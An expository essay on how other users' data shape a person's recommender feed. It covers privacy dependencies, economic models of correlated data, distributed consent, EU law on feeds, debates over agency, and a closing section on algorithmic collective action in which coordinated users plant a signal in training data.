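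Ben is entitled to tell the platform what he likes, but his record also helps it predict what Ana likes, and he has no authority to consent to that on her behalf. Ana has accepted the platform's terms too, but this gave her no say over what Ben discloses.

### How one person's disclosures expose another

A *privacy dependency* arises when what one person discloses reveals something about another. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2020) sorts these dependencies into three types, based on social ties, similarities and differences. Natalie Ram's 2022 review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes the subtypes.

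In a tie-based dependency, an observer learns about a person from their relationships. Suppose Ana joins a video app and follows nobody. Five users who watch climbing videos have already uploaded their phone contacts, and each list includes her number. The app can fill her feed with climbing videos before she has watched anything.

A similarity-based dependency can exist between people who have no relationship, and collaborative filtering creates such dependencies by design. If people who watch clock restoration clips late at night often go on to search for help with insomnia, the app may start showing Ana sleep advice because she watches the same clips. The shared trait may be one people would recognise, such as age, or one that nobody thinks of as defining a group. In the second case, people are less likely to object together because they don't know they belong to a group.

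In a difference-based dependency, other people's disclosures make someone stand out. Suppose Ana and Ben share an account on a television. Once Ben creates his own profile, the app can attribute the remaining viewing to Ana and build a feed from it. If nearly everyone shares their viewing history, the app may also draw conclusions about the few who refuse from their refusal.

Ana could ask her friends not to upload her number, but she can't make a similar request of strangers who watch what she watches, because she has no way of finding them. According to Ram's review, Barocas and Levy think the best remedy for difference-based dependencies is to restrict mass data collection.

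Disclosures by a small group of people can be enough to expose everyone else, which Barocas and Nissenbaum call the "tyranny of the minority". In their example, the US retailer Target studied the purchases of customers who used its baby shower registry and identified their distinctive shopping habits. It then searched other customers' records for the same habits to find women who were likely to be pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum infer that the registered customers were a tiny proportion of Target's customers.

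The accuracy of a statistical pattern depends on how many people supply data and how typical they are, and hardly at all on what fraction of the population they make up. Suppose ten million people watch clock restoration on an app, and only 10,000 of them let it study the rest of their viewing. If those 10,000 are typical, the app can estimate the share of clock fans who also watch bicycle repairs to within about one percentage point. The other 9,990,000 people's refusals hardly affect that estimate. They would matter more if the people who refused had different tastes, because the pattern would then fit them badly. Removing names from the 10,000 records would not prevent this, since the app can learn the same pattern without them.

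In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, Viljoen (2021) distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relations between that person and everyone who shares some relevant trait with them. Consent deals only with the vertical relation. She illustrates this gap with two hypothetical versions of a tool that helps police identify gang members by their tattoos.

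In the first version, the developer trains the tool on photographs of prisoners. A prisoner who had the right to keep his tattoo out of the database would probably do so, which would also protect another man with the same tattoo. In the second version, a former gang member posts pictures of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts and labels them as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. He consents freely and approves of the result, but the police can detain the other man because of a picture that someone else chose to share.

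The other man has a stake in what the tool is used to infer about people with that tattoo, as does everyone else who has one. He has no reason to care whose picture trained the tool. Viljoen accepts that such effects fit the economic definition of an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. But she thinks the term misdescribes the business, because companies collect data largely to relate people to one another, whereas a polluter would gladly eliminate its pollution if it could. She argues for democratic institutions that decide how data are collected and used, since individual rights cannot represent everyone affected.

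The tattoo case is weak evidence about how much harm feeds do, because it involves police powers, but it shows that one person's consent can meet every condition and still leave another person exposed. The same happens in the film example, where 10,000 people freely rated film C and so helped determine whether Ana would see it.

### What Ben's disclosure does to the price of Ana's data

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this dependence as a market in which a platform buys data from users whose tastes are correlated. Suppose one number measures how much Ana likes political videos compared with the average user, and another measures the same for Ben. Each number has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the platform knows nothing about either person, its best guess for Ana is the average, 0, with an error variance of 1.

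Ben now discloses his number. The platform's best linear estimate of Ana's number is 0.8 times Ben's, and the error variance falls to

1 − 0.8² = 0.36

If Ben's number is 1.5, for example, the platform estimates Ana's at 1.2. Ben's disclosure has removed 64% of the variance, so Ana's refusal now protects only the remaining 36%. The 64% figure somewhat overstates her loss, because the typical error (the square root of the variance) has fallen only from 1 to 0.6, which leaves the platform's estimate imprecise.

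A correlation of 0.8 would be high for two strangers, but several weaker correlations can have the same effect. If seven people's tastes each had a correlation of 0.3 with Ana's and none with one another's, their combined data would reduce the error variance to 1 − 7 × 0.3² = 0.37. The diversity of their tastes matters more than the number of people, because similar people provide overlapping information. With 100 people who all had a correlation of 0.3 with Ana and with one another, the error variance would still be about 0.71.

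In the model, the lowest price a user will accept is the value they place on their privacy multiplied by the *additional* information the platform gains when they sell. If Ana values each unit of error variance at v, she would want v for her data when nobody else has sold, but would accept 0.36v once Ben has sold his. Ana's sale lowers the value to Ben of refusing in the same way, so the platform can buy from both of them at the lower price.

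Suppose Ana and Ben both value privacy at 1.5 per unit, and their information is worth 1 per unit to the platform. Sales of their information should not take place, because the users would lose more than the platform would gain.

| | Uncorrelated tastes | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price each accepts if the other sells | 1.50 | 0.54 |
| Cost of buying both records | 3.00 | 1.08 |
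| Value of both records to the platform | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Does the platform buy? | No | Yes |
| Platform's profit | 0 | 0.92 |
| Ana's and Ben's combined loss, after payment | 0 | 1.92 |

With correlated tastes, the sales go ahead and the three parties are worse off by 1.00 overall. People who give away their data for little or nothing may therefore still care about privacy, contrary to a common argument. In the example, Ana accepts 0.54 for something she values at 1.50 because she has already lost most of it.

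These figures assume that data reveal tastes exactly. The formal model adds noise with a variance of 1 to each person's data. Ben's disclosure then leaves an error variance of 0.68, and Ana's price falls from 0.5v to about 0.28v. The discount is smaller, but it works the same way.

The result also depends on an assumption about what users expect of one another. At a price of 0.54, it would also be stable for both Ana and Ben to refuse. If Ben were not selling, Ana would lose 1.50 of privacy by selling for 0.54, so she would refuse too. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that when several outcomes are stable, the platform gets the one it prefers.

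The loss is largest when people who care little about privacy resemble people who care a lot. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with two groups of ten users, where the correlation between any two people in the same group is 0.05. The first group values privacy at 0.9 per unit, slightly less than the information is worth to the platform, so its members always sell their data. If the second group values privacy at 5, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.06 between people in different groups is enough for the market to do more harm than good.

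Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem in this model and can make it worse. A separate tax on each person's data sales could solve it, but Acemoglu and colleagues consider that impractical. They propose that an intermediary transform each person's data to remove its correlation with other people's. This could work for a service that needs Ben's data only to serve Ben. In a personalised feed, it would remove the correlations that collaborative filtering uses, so Ana would lose the recommendations that depend on Ben's record.

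People often want a feed to predict their tastes well, so the model is limited by treating every improvement in the platform's knowledge of Ana as a loss of privacy for her. *The Economics of Social Data (2020)* shows that pooling can harm or help consumers, depending on what their data have in common. If people's tastes are identical and the errors in their data are small and independent, an intermediary can profit from sharing that leaves consumers worse off. If their tastes are unrelated but their data contain the same large error, consumers gain from pooling, although no intermediary can make money from it. For example, if a faulty video player made everyone stop watching early, a platform might mistake the fault for boredom in one person's record but could detect it by comparing many records.

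Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, also finds effects in both directions. In Sun's leading example, an online retailer can share what it knows about a customer with an insurer, which then sets a price for that customer. Customers value the insurance at either 1 or 3. The insurer charges 1 if it believes the chance that the customer values it at 3 is at most one in three, and charges 3 otherwise. In the full model, the retailer's disclosure about one customer also changes the insurer's beliefs about similar customers. Those who would have paid 1 can only lose, because their price may rise to 3, while those who would have paid 3 can only gain.

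Sun therefore rejects both a ban on disclosure and a free market in data, and proposes giving each customer the right to decide whether a company may use someone else's record to set *her* price. This moves consent from the person who supplies the data to the person affected by them. In the model, it preserves the gains and prevents the losses, because customers agree exactly when the information would help them. This would be difficult to copy in a feed, because Ana usually can't tell whether a particular inference will improve her recommendations. But she could at least decide whether the platform may use certain kinds of inference, such as guesses about her health.

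### How well contacts predict a person

The economic models assume that people's data are correlated, so researchers have to measure how much other people's data reveal in practice. The best-known estimate comes from Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019), who studied what Twitter users wrote. Lovato and colleagues report the estimate as showing that someone who has only the data of a person's social ties can reach about 95% of the predictive accuracy attainable for that person. Bagrow and colleagues also found that data from eight or nine contacts were enough to predict a person as well as the person's own posts did.

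Bagrow and colleagues estimated an upper limit on how well any method could predict a person's next words from earlier text. The 95% figure is a share of that limit. If the best possible method could predict 60% of Ana's words, her contacts' posts would allow about 57%. Nobody had built a system that achieved this. The predictability of people's words is also weak evidence of how well their contacts reveal private matters such as health or sexuality.

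David Garcia tested more sensitive traits in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (2017). A *shadow profile* is a set of inferences about someone who has never joined a service, based on data from people who have. Garcia used records from Friendster, a defunct social network, to reconstruct its growth. He treated people who had not yet joined as non-users and tested whether members' profiles and contact lists could predict the non-users' sexual orientation and relationship status. The predictions were better than chance. They improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and each factor increased the other's effect. The predictions were still probabilistic, and an old friendship network may not represent today's feeds.

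Kozitsin and Proskurnikov's newer study of likes on VKontakte also suggests that people's contacts reveal some information about them, but far from all of it. That study and the older ones concern tie-based dependencies. A platform that can also compare Ana with millions of strangers may infer more about her than it could from her contacts' data alone, so these results don't set an upper limit on what it could infer.

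### Consent that depends on other people's settings

If data belong partly to several people, one response is to make consent conditional on what those people do. Lovato and colleagues call this *distributed consent* and tested it in simulations on Facebook friendship networks. Their imaginary users can choose between three settings:

- **Setting 0:** share data with all contacts and allow outside apps to collect it.
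- **Setting 1:** share with all contacts but don't give outside apps direct access.
- **Setting 2:** share only with contacts who use setting 1 or 2.

Setting 2 is the new one. It stops Ana's data from reaching friends whose apps could pass them on.

In the simulation, two-thirds of users keep the default, setting 0, and the rest choose setting 1 or 2. An outside company gains direct access to 1% of the accounts on setting 0. Through each of these accounts, it can also observe people up to two steps away along links that carry data. When nobody uses setting 2, the company can observe between 90% and 100% of the population.

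A few people using setting 2 make little difference, because nearly all of their contacts can still expose them. Once roughly one user in five adopts it, the share of people the company can observe starts to fall sharply. At about one in four, a large connected group forms that the company cannot observe. Lovato and colleagues report that when the whole remaining third uses setting 2, close to half of all accounts are protected, although the settings block only about 22% of the flow of data.

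If a random third of people choose setting 2 and the rest choose setting 0, about four in nine friendships join one person of each kind. In these friendships, data still flow one way but not the other, so the total flow falls by two-ninths, which is the 22% given above.

Some people on setting 1 also benefit because their contacts become harder to observe, but the effect is small. Over 95% of people on this setting stay visible at every level of adoption, because one exposed friend is enough to reveal them.

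Protection largely disappears when people use two platforms with separate settings. Lovato and colleagues simulated this by duplicating the network and letting the company move between the copies. They then introduced a "consent passport", which applies the same preferences on every platform. When half of those using setting 2 had a passport, no large protected group appeared. The settings protected a larger share of users than the share of data flow they blocked only when about 95% or more of those using setting 2 had a passport.

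The simulations assign settings at random, but privacy-conscious people may have privacy-conscious friends, which would probably make it easier for protected groups to form. Distributed consent hides users from an outside company that has to reach them through their friends. The more basic problem for personalised feeds is that the platform itself stores everyone's data, whatever their setting, and can keep learning from all of it. To limit that, users would need a say over the platform's training, perhaps through a body such as a data cooperative that negotiates for them.

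### Whether Ben has a duty to keep quiet

If Ben's disclosures expose Ana, he might have a duty not to make them. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *Privacy Is Power* (2020) that "no individual has the moral authority to sell their data", because it includes other people's personal data. In *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense*, Munch and Mainz (2023) examine a general form of this claim, that people have a duty not to share information about themselves if it lets somebody infer what another person has a right to keep private.

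Munch and Mainz object that such a duty would permit the use of force. On the standard theory of self-defence, people may harm someone who poses an unjustified threat to them if there are grounds to prefer the defender's interests and the harm is necessary and proportionate. If Ben wrongs Ana by sharing his own data, he poses an unjustified threat. She could then be entitled to hack his account, or even break into his flat and destroy his phone, if nothing milder would stop him. Munch and Mainz find this implausible in many ordinary cases, and conclude that sharing one's own data may threaten others' privacy without being unjustified.

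Their clearest example is a home DNA test, which reveals information about the user's relatives. Someone who takes the test to check for a potentially fatal disorder has a good reason, and it seems wrong for the relatives to stop them by force. A duty that applied whenever a disclosure exposed private information about others would not take that reason into account.

People who believe in the duty can resist the conclusion about force in several ways, and Munch and Mainz answer four of them. One objection is that Ben is blameless because he doesn't understand what his data reveal. Munch and Mainz reply that some people do understand, and that many philosophers allow self-defence even against blameless threats. Another objection is that Ana should act against the platform instead. They agree that the platform may be the better target, but point out that it may be too powerful for her to stop.

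A third reply is that some moral duties are not enforceable. Most people think this about the duty to be faithful to a spouse. Munch and Mainz respond that people may use mild force to protect their privacy even when the intrusion would cause no further harm, for instance to drive off a stalker watching them in the shower.

The remaining reply, that each person's contribution is too small to matter, bears most directly on feeds. Munch and Mainz answer with a case in which 110 people each pour a litre of water into a bath to drown someone, when 100 litres would be enough. No single helper is necessary, yet the victim may surely fight back against them. The comparison with feeds is imperfect, partly because the helpers, unlike Ben when he rates films, know that they are taking part in a killing. Also, if Ana stopped one of the 10,000 people who rated film C, the system would still learn almost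 the same thing, so force against that person would achieve nothing. Munch and Mainz reply that she might then be entitled to stop enough people to make a difference, or to resist without any guarantee of success. That may preserve the logic of their argument, but it makes the supposed duty look less plausible, because it is hard to see why Ben owes it to Ana to withhold his ratings if doing so would not protect her.

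Munch and Mainz raise a different objection to the duty in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*. They argue that people can have a duty only if they can access the facts that determine it. Suppose a man tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly, and is careful to mention nothing medical. The friend, who has read a lot of medical journals, works out what is wrong with the brother. The man could not have foreseen this, so it would be unfair to say that he violated his brother's privacy. Users of a feed know even less about what a platform can infer from their likes. Genetic tests are an exception, because it is common knowledge that relatives share genes.

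This argument would be weaker if platforms clearly told users what they infer about other people. Munch and Mainz accept that this could happen but think it unlikely. They also accept that someone who knowingly supplies data for harmful predictions may be doing wrong, though they would not call it a violation of privacy.

Neither argument makes Ben's consent sufficient to justify what happens to Ana. Ben may be free to share his ratings, but the platform still needs another justification for using them to draw conclusions about her. Munch and Mainz themselves suggest that companies may have a duty not to exploit privacy dependencies, and that people may owe one another better regulation. Ram's review attributes a similar view to Barocas and Levy, who hold that people can barely manage their own privacy, so making them responsible for everyone else's is not the answer.

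### What the law reaches

Most legal rights over feeds in the European Union belong to individuals, and they distinguish facts about Ana from patterns learned from others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. This includes Ana's viewing history and any prediction the platform attaches to her account, even if the prediction is based on other people's behaviour.

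Under Article 17 of the GDPR, Ana can have personal data about her erased in some circumstances, such as when she withdraws consent and the platform has no other legal basis for keeping the data. Under Article 21, she can object to processing, including profiling, that the platform justifies by its own "legitimate interests". The platform must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. If she objects to the use of her data for direct marketing, the platform must always stop that use. She cannot object under Article 21 where the platform relies on her consent, but she can withdraw that consent at any time. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

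In the film example, if Ana's request for erasure succeeded, the service would delete her ratings and her user vector. It would keep the ratings that 10,000 other people gave film C and the item vector it learned from them. If she later opened a new account and rated films A and B again, the service would give her a user vector much like the old one. Ben has the same rights over his own record, so he could change what Ana sees by having his ratings deleted, and she has no right to make him do so or to stop him.

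It is less clear what happens to the traces Ana's own data leave in a trained model. The GDPR does not specifically require a company to retrain a model after erasing someone's records. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that authorities must assess case by case whether a model still contains personal data. It added that they may order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully. Such an order could remove what a system had learned from many people at once, but it would come from a regulator and require a breach of the law. A user who dislikes what a platform has learned from others cannot demand it.

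The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommendation more directly. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small companies, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some count for more than others. A platform that offers several ranking options must let users switch between them easily from the part of the service where the ranking takes place. Ana can therefore find out that other people's behaviour affects her feed, but Article 27 gives her no power to change what the system has learned from that behaviour.

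Article 38 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not use profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. This lets Ana stop the platform from applying learned patterns to her record in that feed, but it does not entitle her to a feed free of other people's influence. A chronological feed would satisfy Article 38, and so would a list of the most popular videos in her country, which is built entirely from pooled signals.

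A Dutch case tested how easy it must be to use such an option. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made their non-profiled feeds hard to find and returned users to the profiled feed when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in interim proceedings that this broke the Digital Services Act. It ordered Meta to give users in the Netherlands a direct and simple way to choose a non-profiled feed, and to keep that choice until the user changed it. Meta faced a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million, and said it would appeal. The order did not require Meta to delete what it had learned from these users' behaviour or anyone else's, or to retrain its models.

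## Whether dependence on others reduces a person's agency

Suppose Ana never validly agreed to let Ben's record shape her feed. She could complain that nobody asked her, but she would not necessarily be less able to run her own life. That depends on what *agency* means, and writers on feeds use the word in at least four senses.

A person has *options* if they can reach things worth seeing, either in the feed or by searching. Recourse, the share of unseen items a user can reach by changing their own behaviour, measures part of this. A person has *influence* if their actions change what they see, and *understanding* if they know roughly why they see it. They are free from *unchecked power* if nobody can change what they see at will and without answering to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003) describes the opposite condition as depending on other people's decisions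 with "no come-back" against them.

### Three users

Ana's friends all start liking betting clips. The platform takes friends' likes into account, so betting clips go from 2 in every 100 posts in her feed to 20. She gets them down to 8 by pressing "Not interested" on every one.

Carla loves videos about repairing hurdy-gurdies, which only 40 other people on the platform watch. The system has too little data to distinguish these videos from violin lessons, so her likes mostly bring her violin lessons. She builds recommender systems for a living and knows exactly what is going wrong.

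In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of Eli, who likes food and lives in Princeton, New Jersey. The town is too small for anyone to run an account about its restaurants, so Eli has nothing to follow. But TikTok can pick out the occasional video about a Princeton restaurant from accounts that mostly post about other things. Suppose TikTok gets better at finding these videos because strangers start watching more of them.

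| | Ana | Carla | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | All still there, but 18 posts in every 100 have made way for betting | Few in the feed, though a search finds them | More than he could have found alone |
| Influence | She can remove 12 of the 18 extra clips | Her likes bring the wrong videos | He did not cause the change, but his likes now work better |
| Understanding | Low | High | Low |
| Freedom from unchecked power | The company decides how much friends' likes count | The company decides whether to cater for small audiences | The company could withdraw the improvement tomorrow |

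Carla gets little from her feed even though she understands it perfectly, and Eli does well without understanding anything. Only the bottom row is about the same for all three, because it depends on who runs the system, not on what other users do.

### The argument in steps

The case for saying that pooled personalisation reduces agency runs as follows:

1. What a person sees in a feed depends partly on other people's behaviour.
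2. The person cannot foresee, refuse or reverse that part.
3. What people see shapes what they believe and choose.
4. Agency requires some control over what shapes one's choices.
5. Therefore, pooled personalisation reduces agency.

Hardly anyone disputes the opening premise. Narayanan explains that the large platforms mostly predict how someone will react to a post from how similar people reacted to similar posts. A critic could still object that the word "part" suggests other people have taken a share of the feed that would otherwise be Ana's. In the film example, the service needed both her ratings and Ben's to recommend anything, so there was no such share. But the premise requires only that other people can change Ana's feed while her own behaviour stays the same, as her friends do with the betting clips.

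### Leaving, or following accounts directly

At first glance, Ana seems able to refuse this influence by closing her account, or by switching to a chronological feed and choosing whom to follow.

Following accounts directly works only for material that some account reliably supplies, so it wouldn't work for Eli's restaurants. It also works only if she follows few enough accounts to keep up with them. Narayanan cites Instagram's estimate that by 2016, before it introduced ranking, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

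In *Digital Domination*, Aytac argues that leaving a platform means giving up too much to be a real alternative. A few companies control the places where public attention gathers, and one person who goes elsewhere can't take the audience along. The argument is convincing for the people Aytac is writing about, citizens who want to take part in public debate. Somebody who uses TikTok for recipes would lose much less by leaving.

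The premise is therefore too broad. Ana can refuse the influence of the pool, though what she gives up by doing so depends on what she uses the platform for. She can't foresee which actions by friends or strangers will change her feed, and she can't undo what the system has learned from them. She can use "Not interested" to resist the betting clips, but the system keeps receiving her friends' likes.

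### Whether exposure changes people

Narayanan also gives a reason to doubt that feeds shape people much. As of 2023, users of most platforms engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and TikTok users with only a little over 5%.

On the other hand, 1% of 300 posts a day is three a day, or about 1,100 a year, and people can absorb a post without reacting to it. The experiments on real feeds support a limited version of the premise. Turning ranking on changed some X users' political views, but turning it off had no comparable effect on X, Facebook or Instagram.

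Narayanan argues that these algorithms predict individuals poorly but work well in the aggregate. If a million people see a betting clip and 1% respond, that is 10,000 people. The total matters for public policy, but it doesn't show that Ana in particular has lost control of her choices.

Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that a platform's influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts users' autonomy at risk and the platform could refrain from it. This argument doesn't require proof of an effect on any particular person. Similarly, exposing people to asbestos is wrong whether or not any of them falls ill. This may be a good reason to regulate platforms, but it doesn't show that their influence reduces anyone's agency, because people can be wronged by being put at risk even if the harm never occurs.

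Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish being able to act autonomously from having a right to be treated as someone who can. A misleading advertising campaign may violate that right even when experienced users see through it.

### Editors, friends and markets

If agency required control over everything that shapes a person's choices, nobody would have had it. Newspaper editors decided what earlier generations read, friends pass on their tastes, and shops stock what other people buy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, early feminist writers were suspicious of the notion of autonomy for a related reason. They thought it presupposed an "atomistic" person, ideally self-sufficient and unaffected by social relationships.

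Bonicalzi and colleagues also deny that autonomy means independence from every outside influence. They sort the main theories into two groups. In the first, people act autonomously when they act on motives they recognise as their own, wherever those motives came from. In the second, they act autonomously when they can grasp and respond to good reasons for acting. If Ana sees a betting clip, thinks it over and places a small bet she is happy with, she meets both conditions, even though the clip reached her because her friends liked it. If she has resolved to stop gambling and the clips wear her down, she fails to meet at least the first, whether she saw them because of her friends' likes or on a billboard.

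Graff nevertheless sees a difference between a feed and a friend. Alice, for example, has decided to spend her evenings learning French. Her feed shows her photos of friends at parties, which make her dissatisfied with her life, and then an advertisement for concert tickets. She buys two. She might also have agreed to go if her friend Brandon had happened to message her at that moment to suggest the concert. But Brandon would have sent the message whatever her mood, whereas the system selected this sequence because users like Alice had clicked on such advertisements after seeing such photos.

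One lost evening matters little, but Graff is concerned that the system will do the same whenever Alice logs in, until she gives up French and perhaps stops thinking of herself as curious about languages. On this view, autonomy comes in degrees and depends partly on whether a person's choices fit their longer-term projects.

Graff offers the story as an illustration, not as evidence that this happens often. It is also a better objection to the system's goal than to pooling records of people's behaviour. The system uses other people's behaviour to find the moment when Alice is most likely to click. It could use similar records to find out what people like Alice were still glad to have seen a month later, and she would depend on strangers just as much. Narayanan warns against assuming that all recommendation must maximise engagement, and points out that chronological feeds aren't neutral either.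 The comparison with editors and friends therefore justifies depending on other people, but not a system that learns when a particular person is easiest to sway.

### People who do not want more control

The premise about control also seems to require something that many users don't care about. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) accepts that many people ignore the feed controls they have, but notes that this finding covers only existing buttons such as "See fewer posts like this". People might use better ones, and they may ignore the existing ones because they can't see them working. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) concludes from tests of a prototype that agency requires both the ability to act and evidence that one's actions matter.

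Brown also cites an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. These limits control how much people see, not what they see, but the result suggests that people who never use a feed button may still want help restraining their habits.

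Some people prefer to let the feed choose, and handing over a choice can itself be an exercise of agency. For example, Ana might let Ben pick the restaurant. She knows his tastes, and she can overrule him next time. Letting a feed choose is similar only to the extent that she knows roughly how it chooses and can take the choice back.

### What people learn about themselves from strangers

Even if all four premises were true, pooling might give people more than it takes away, because it helps them find things they could never have found alone. Eli's restaurants are a modest example. Brown discusses a more important one about *authenticity*, or being true to oneself.

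Brown thinks authenticity has several parts and focuses on two. *Volitional alignment*, an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, means acting on the desires one endorses on reflection. An addict who tries to quit and fails lacks it. *Self-understanding* means knowing what those desires are, or knowing oneself well enough to form good ones.

Feeds tend to harm volitional alignment because they learn from behaviour, which is ambiguous. Somebody who stops at a video for twelve seconds may love it, hate it, or have looked up to answer their spouse. Combining many viewers' records removes some of this ambiguity, but the rest affects what other people are shown. Interruptions happen during all kinds of video, so among 10,000 viewers they largely cancel out. But if most viewers stop to watch a car crash and wish they hadn't, the system will treat their stopping as interest and show the crash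 to other users, even though most of the viewers don't endorse that interest.

Data about other people can also help a person understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". Those recommendations probably drew on the habits of users with similar histories, in which case other people's behaviour helped House learn something about herself.

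The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to relying on algorithms for this kind of knowledge because they generalise about groups, while it is up to each person what they believe and want. Brown replies that House used the recommendations to raise a question about herself and then answered it, rather than simply accepting the algorithm's conclusion.

People can also misjudge what their feeds reveal about them. Brown imagines Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim and notices that much of her feed is aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like one, and starts to see less of her conservative relatives. But she may be shown this content because she lives in Whitechapel, an area of London with many Muslim residents. Ana could make a similar mistake if she took the betting clips as a sign that she has a weakness for gambling, when they appeared because of her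 friends' likes.

Telling Farah that "users like you" watched these posts wouldn't help her unless she was also told how those users were like her. That may be hard to do honestly. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn that user-friendly explanations can satisfy people's desire for a meaningful story without representing what the system did. The temptation to offer such a story is greater with a model like X's, which keeps no list of similar users to consult.

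Having more influence over a feed can even reduce a person's understanding. If House had chosen every playlist herself, she would probably never have come across the sapphic one. Brown proposes controls that reveal how the system has grouped people. For example, a platform could tell users that they often watch videos popular with a certain community and ask whether they want more.

### Who holds the power

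A person can gain options and become more dependent at the same time. Aytac compares joining a social media platform to taking out a loan, which gives the borrower more choices but may also give the lender the power to interfere with them.

The comparison is based on the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. "Arbitrarily" here means outside the control of the person affected. Making an option harder to choose counts as interference, even if the option remains available. For example, Ana can still avoid betting clips, but now she has to keep pressing a button.

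By this definition, Ana's friends don't dominate her. None of them decides how much a like counts, and most of them probably don't know that their likes affect her feed. The company sets that weight and can change it without asking her, as X did when it introduced its boost for mutual follows. Some political theorists think that domination can also be diffuse, with nobody in charge, and on their view a crowd of users might dominate her. Aytac sets that possibility aside because the platforms' power is centralised and under the deliberate control of companies.

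The Dutch court order requiring Meta to preserve users' choice of feed is one limit on the company's power, but Aytac argues that regulation still leaves companies wide discretion and tends to lag behind the technology. Aytac answers the objection that a few unwanted posts are trivial by arguing that interference which is minor for each person can have serious effects when it reaches large groups. This is a good reply when the harm is to democracy, which is Aytac's subject, but it gives less reason to think that Ana herself has suffered a serious loss.

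It is also debatable whether freedom from such power is part of agency or only protects it. In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) criticises theories on which people are autonomous only if their social conditions are good. Khader argues that, in the unjust conditions many people face, such theories fail to limit paternalism and can reinforce oppression. Feeds are a much milder case, but the same problem could arise. If living under a company's unchecked power meant that Ana had no real agency, a regulator could more easily dismiss her preferences as not truly hers. It is safer to say that she has agency but that the company's power makes it insecure.

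### The conclusion that survives

The five-step argument fails as a claim about agency in general, because its premises concern control and its conclusion covers much more.

If agency means having options, pooling data usually increases it. Carla is a partial exception. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that recommenders tend to favour items that are already popular and overlook others that would interest minorities. But Carla's problem is that too few people share her taste, and deleting everyone else's data would not help her find more hurdy-gurdies. She is worse off only if the feed displaces other ways of finding them.

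If agency means influence, whether relying on others reduces it depends on what a pooled feed is compared with. In a feed of followed accounts, every follow and unfollow has a definite effect, so Ana gives up some control when she moves to a pooled feed. If a ranked feed matched topics only to her own record, her friends' enthusiasm for betting would not affect what she sees. However, her likes would be less effective at finding her new things, because the system could not learn what else people with the same likes tend to enjoy.

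The argument that dependence on others reduces agency does hold for understanding, because Ana can't observe most of the behaviour that determines what she sees. This is true of any platform that pools its users' behaviour, whoever runs it and whatever its aims. Better explanations could restore some of her understanding, but probably not all of it.

The argument also succeeds if agency means freedom from unchecked power, although the loss of agency comes from the company's control over users' combined records rather than from combining them. If users had a real say in how the company combines their records, likes from Ana's friends could still fill her feed with betting clips, but the company could no longer decide alone how much those likes count.

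## What users can change by acting together

Only the company decides how much each like counts, but users supply the likes. If enough people change what they rate, save or watch, the system learns something different even if the company doesn't change its code. A *collective* is a group of users who coordinate their behaviour to change what the system learns, and researchers call the practice *algorithmic collective action*.

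In the film example, a false rating from Ana would barely move film C's item vector, because 10,000 other people's ratings also determine it. If 2,000 of those people agreed to change their ratings together, they would control about a fifth of the ratings and could shift what the system recommends to people who didn't know about the plan.

### How large the group has to be

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, set out a simple model of such groups. The company trains its system on a mixture:

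training data = α × data altered by the collective + (1 − α) × everyone else's data

Here α is the collective's share of the population. The *critical mass* is the smallest α at which some strategy reaches a chosen success rate. For one person among millions, α is close to zero.

A collective can try to plant a signal. Suppose some people who post on a video site want it to classify any video with a certain invisible watermark as high quality. They add the watermark to their own videos and make sure those videos carry a "high quality" label in the training data. Their success is the chance that a random video would get the label if somebody added the watermark to it. If the company's classifier makes the best possible use of its data, then

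success ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) ÷ α

where ξ is the share of ordinary videos that already contain the watermark, and Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how strongly those videos point to a different label. (In a 2024 revision, Hardt and colleagues corrected the version of the analysis that covers imperfect classifiers.)

In the least favourable case, Δ = 1, a collective of one person in 1,000 succeeds at least 90% of the time if one ordinary video in 10,000 contains the watermark. If one video in 100 contains it, the same guarantee requires about 9% of the population. The collective has to outweigh only the data that contain the same signal, so a small group can have a large effect where other people have supplied little data, but Film C is much harder to influence because it has 10,000 ratings.

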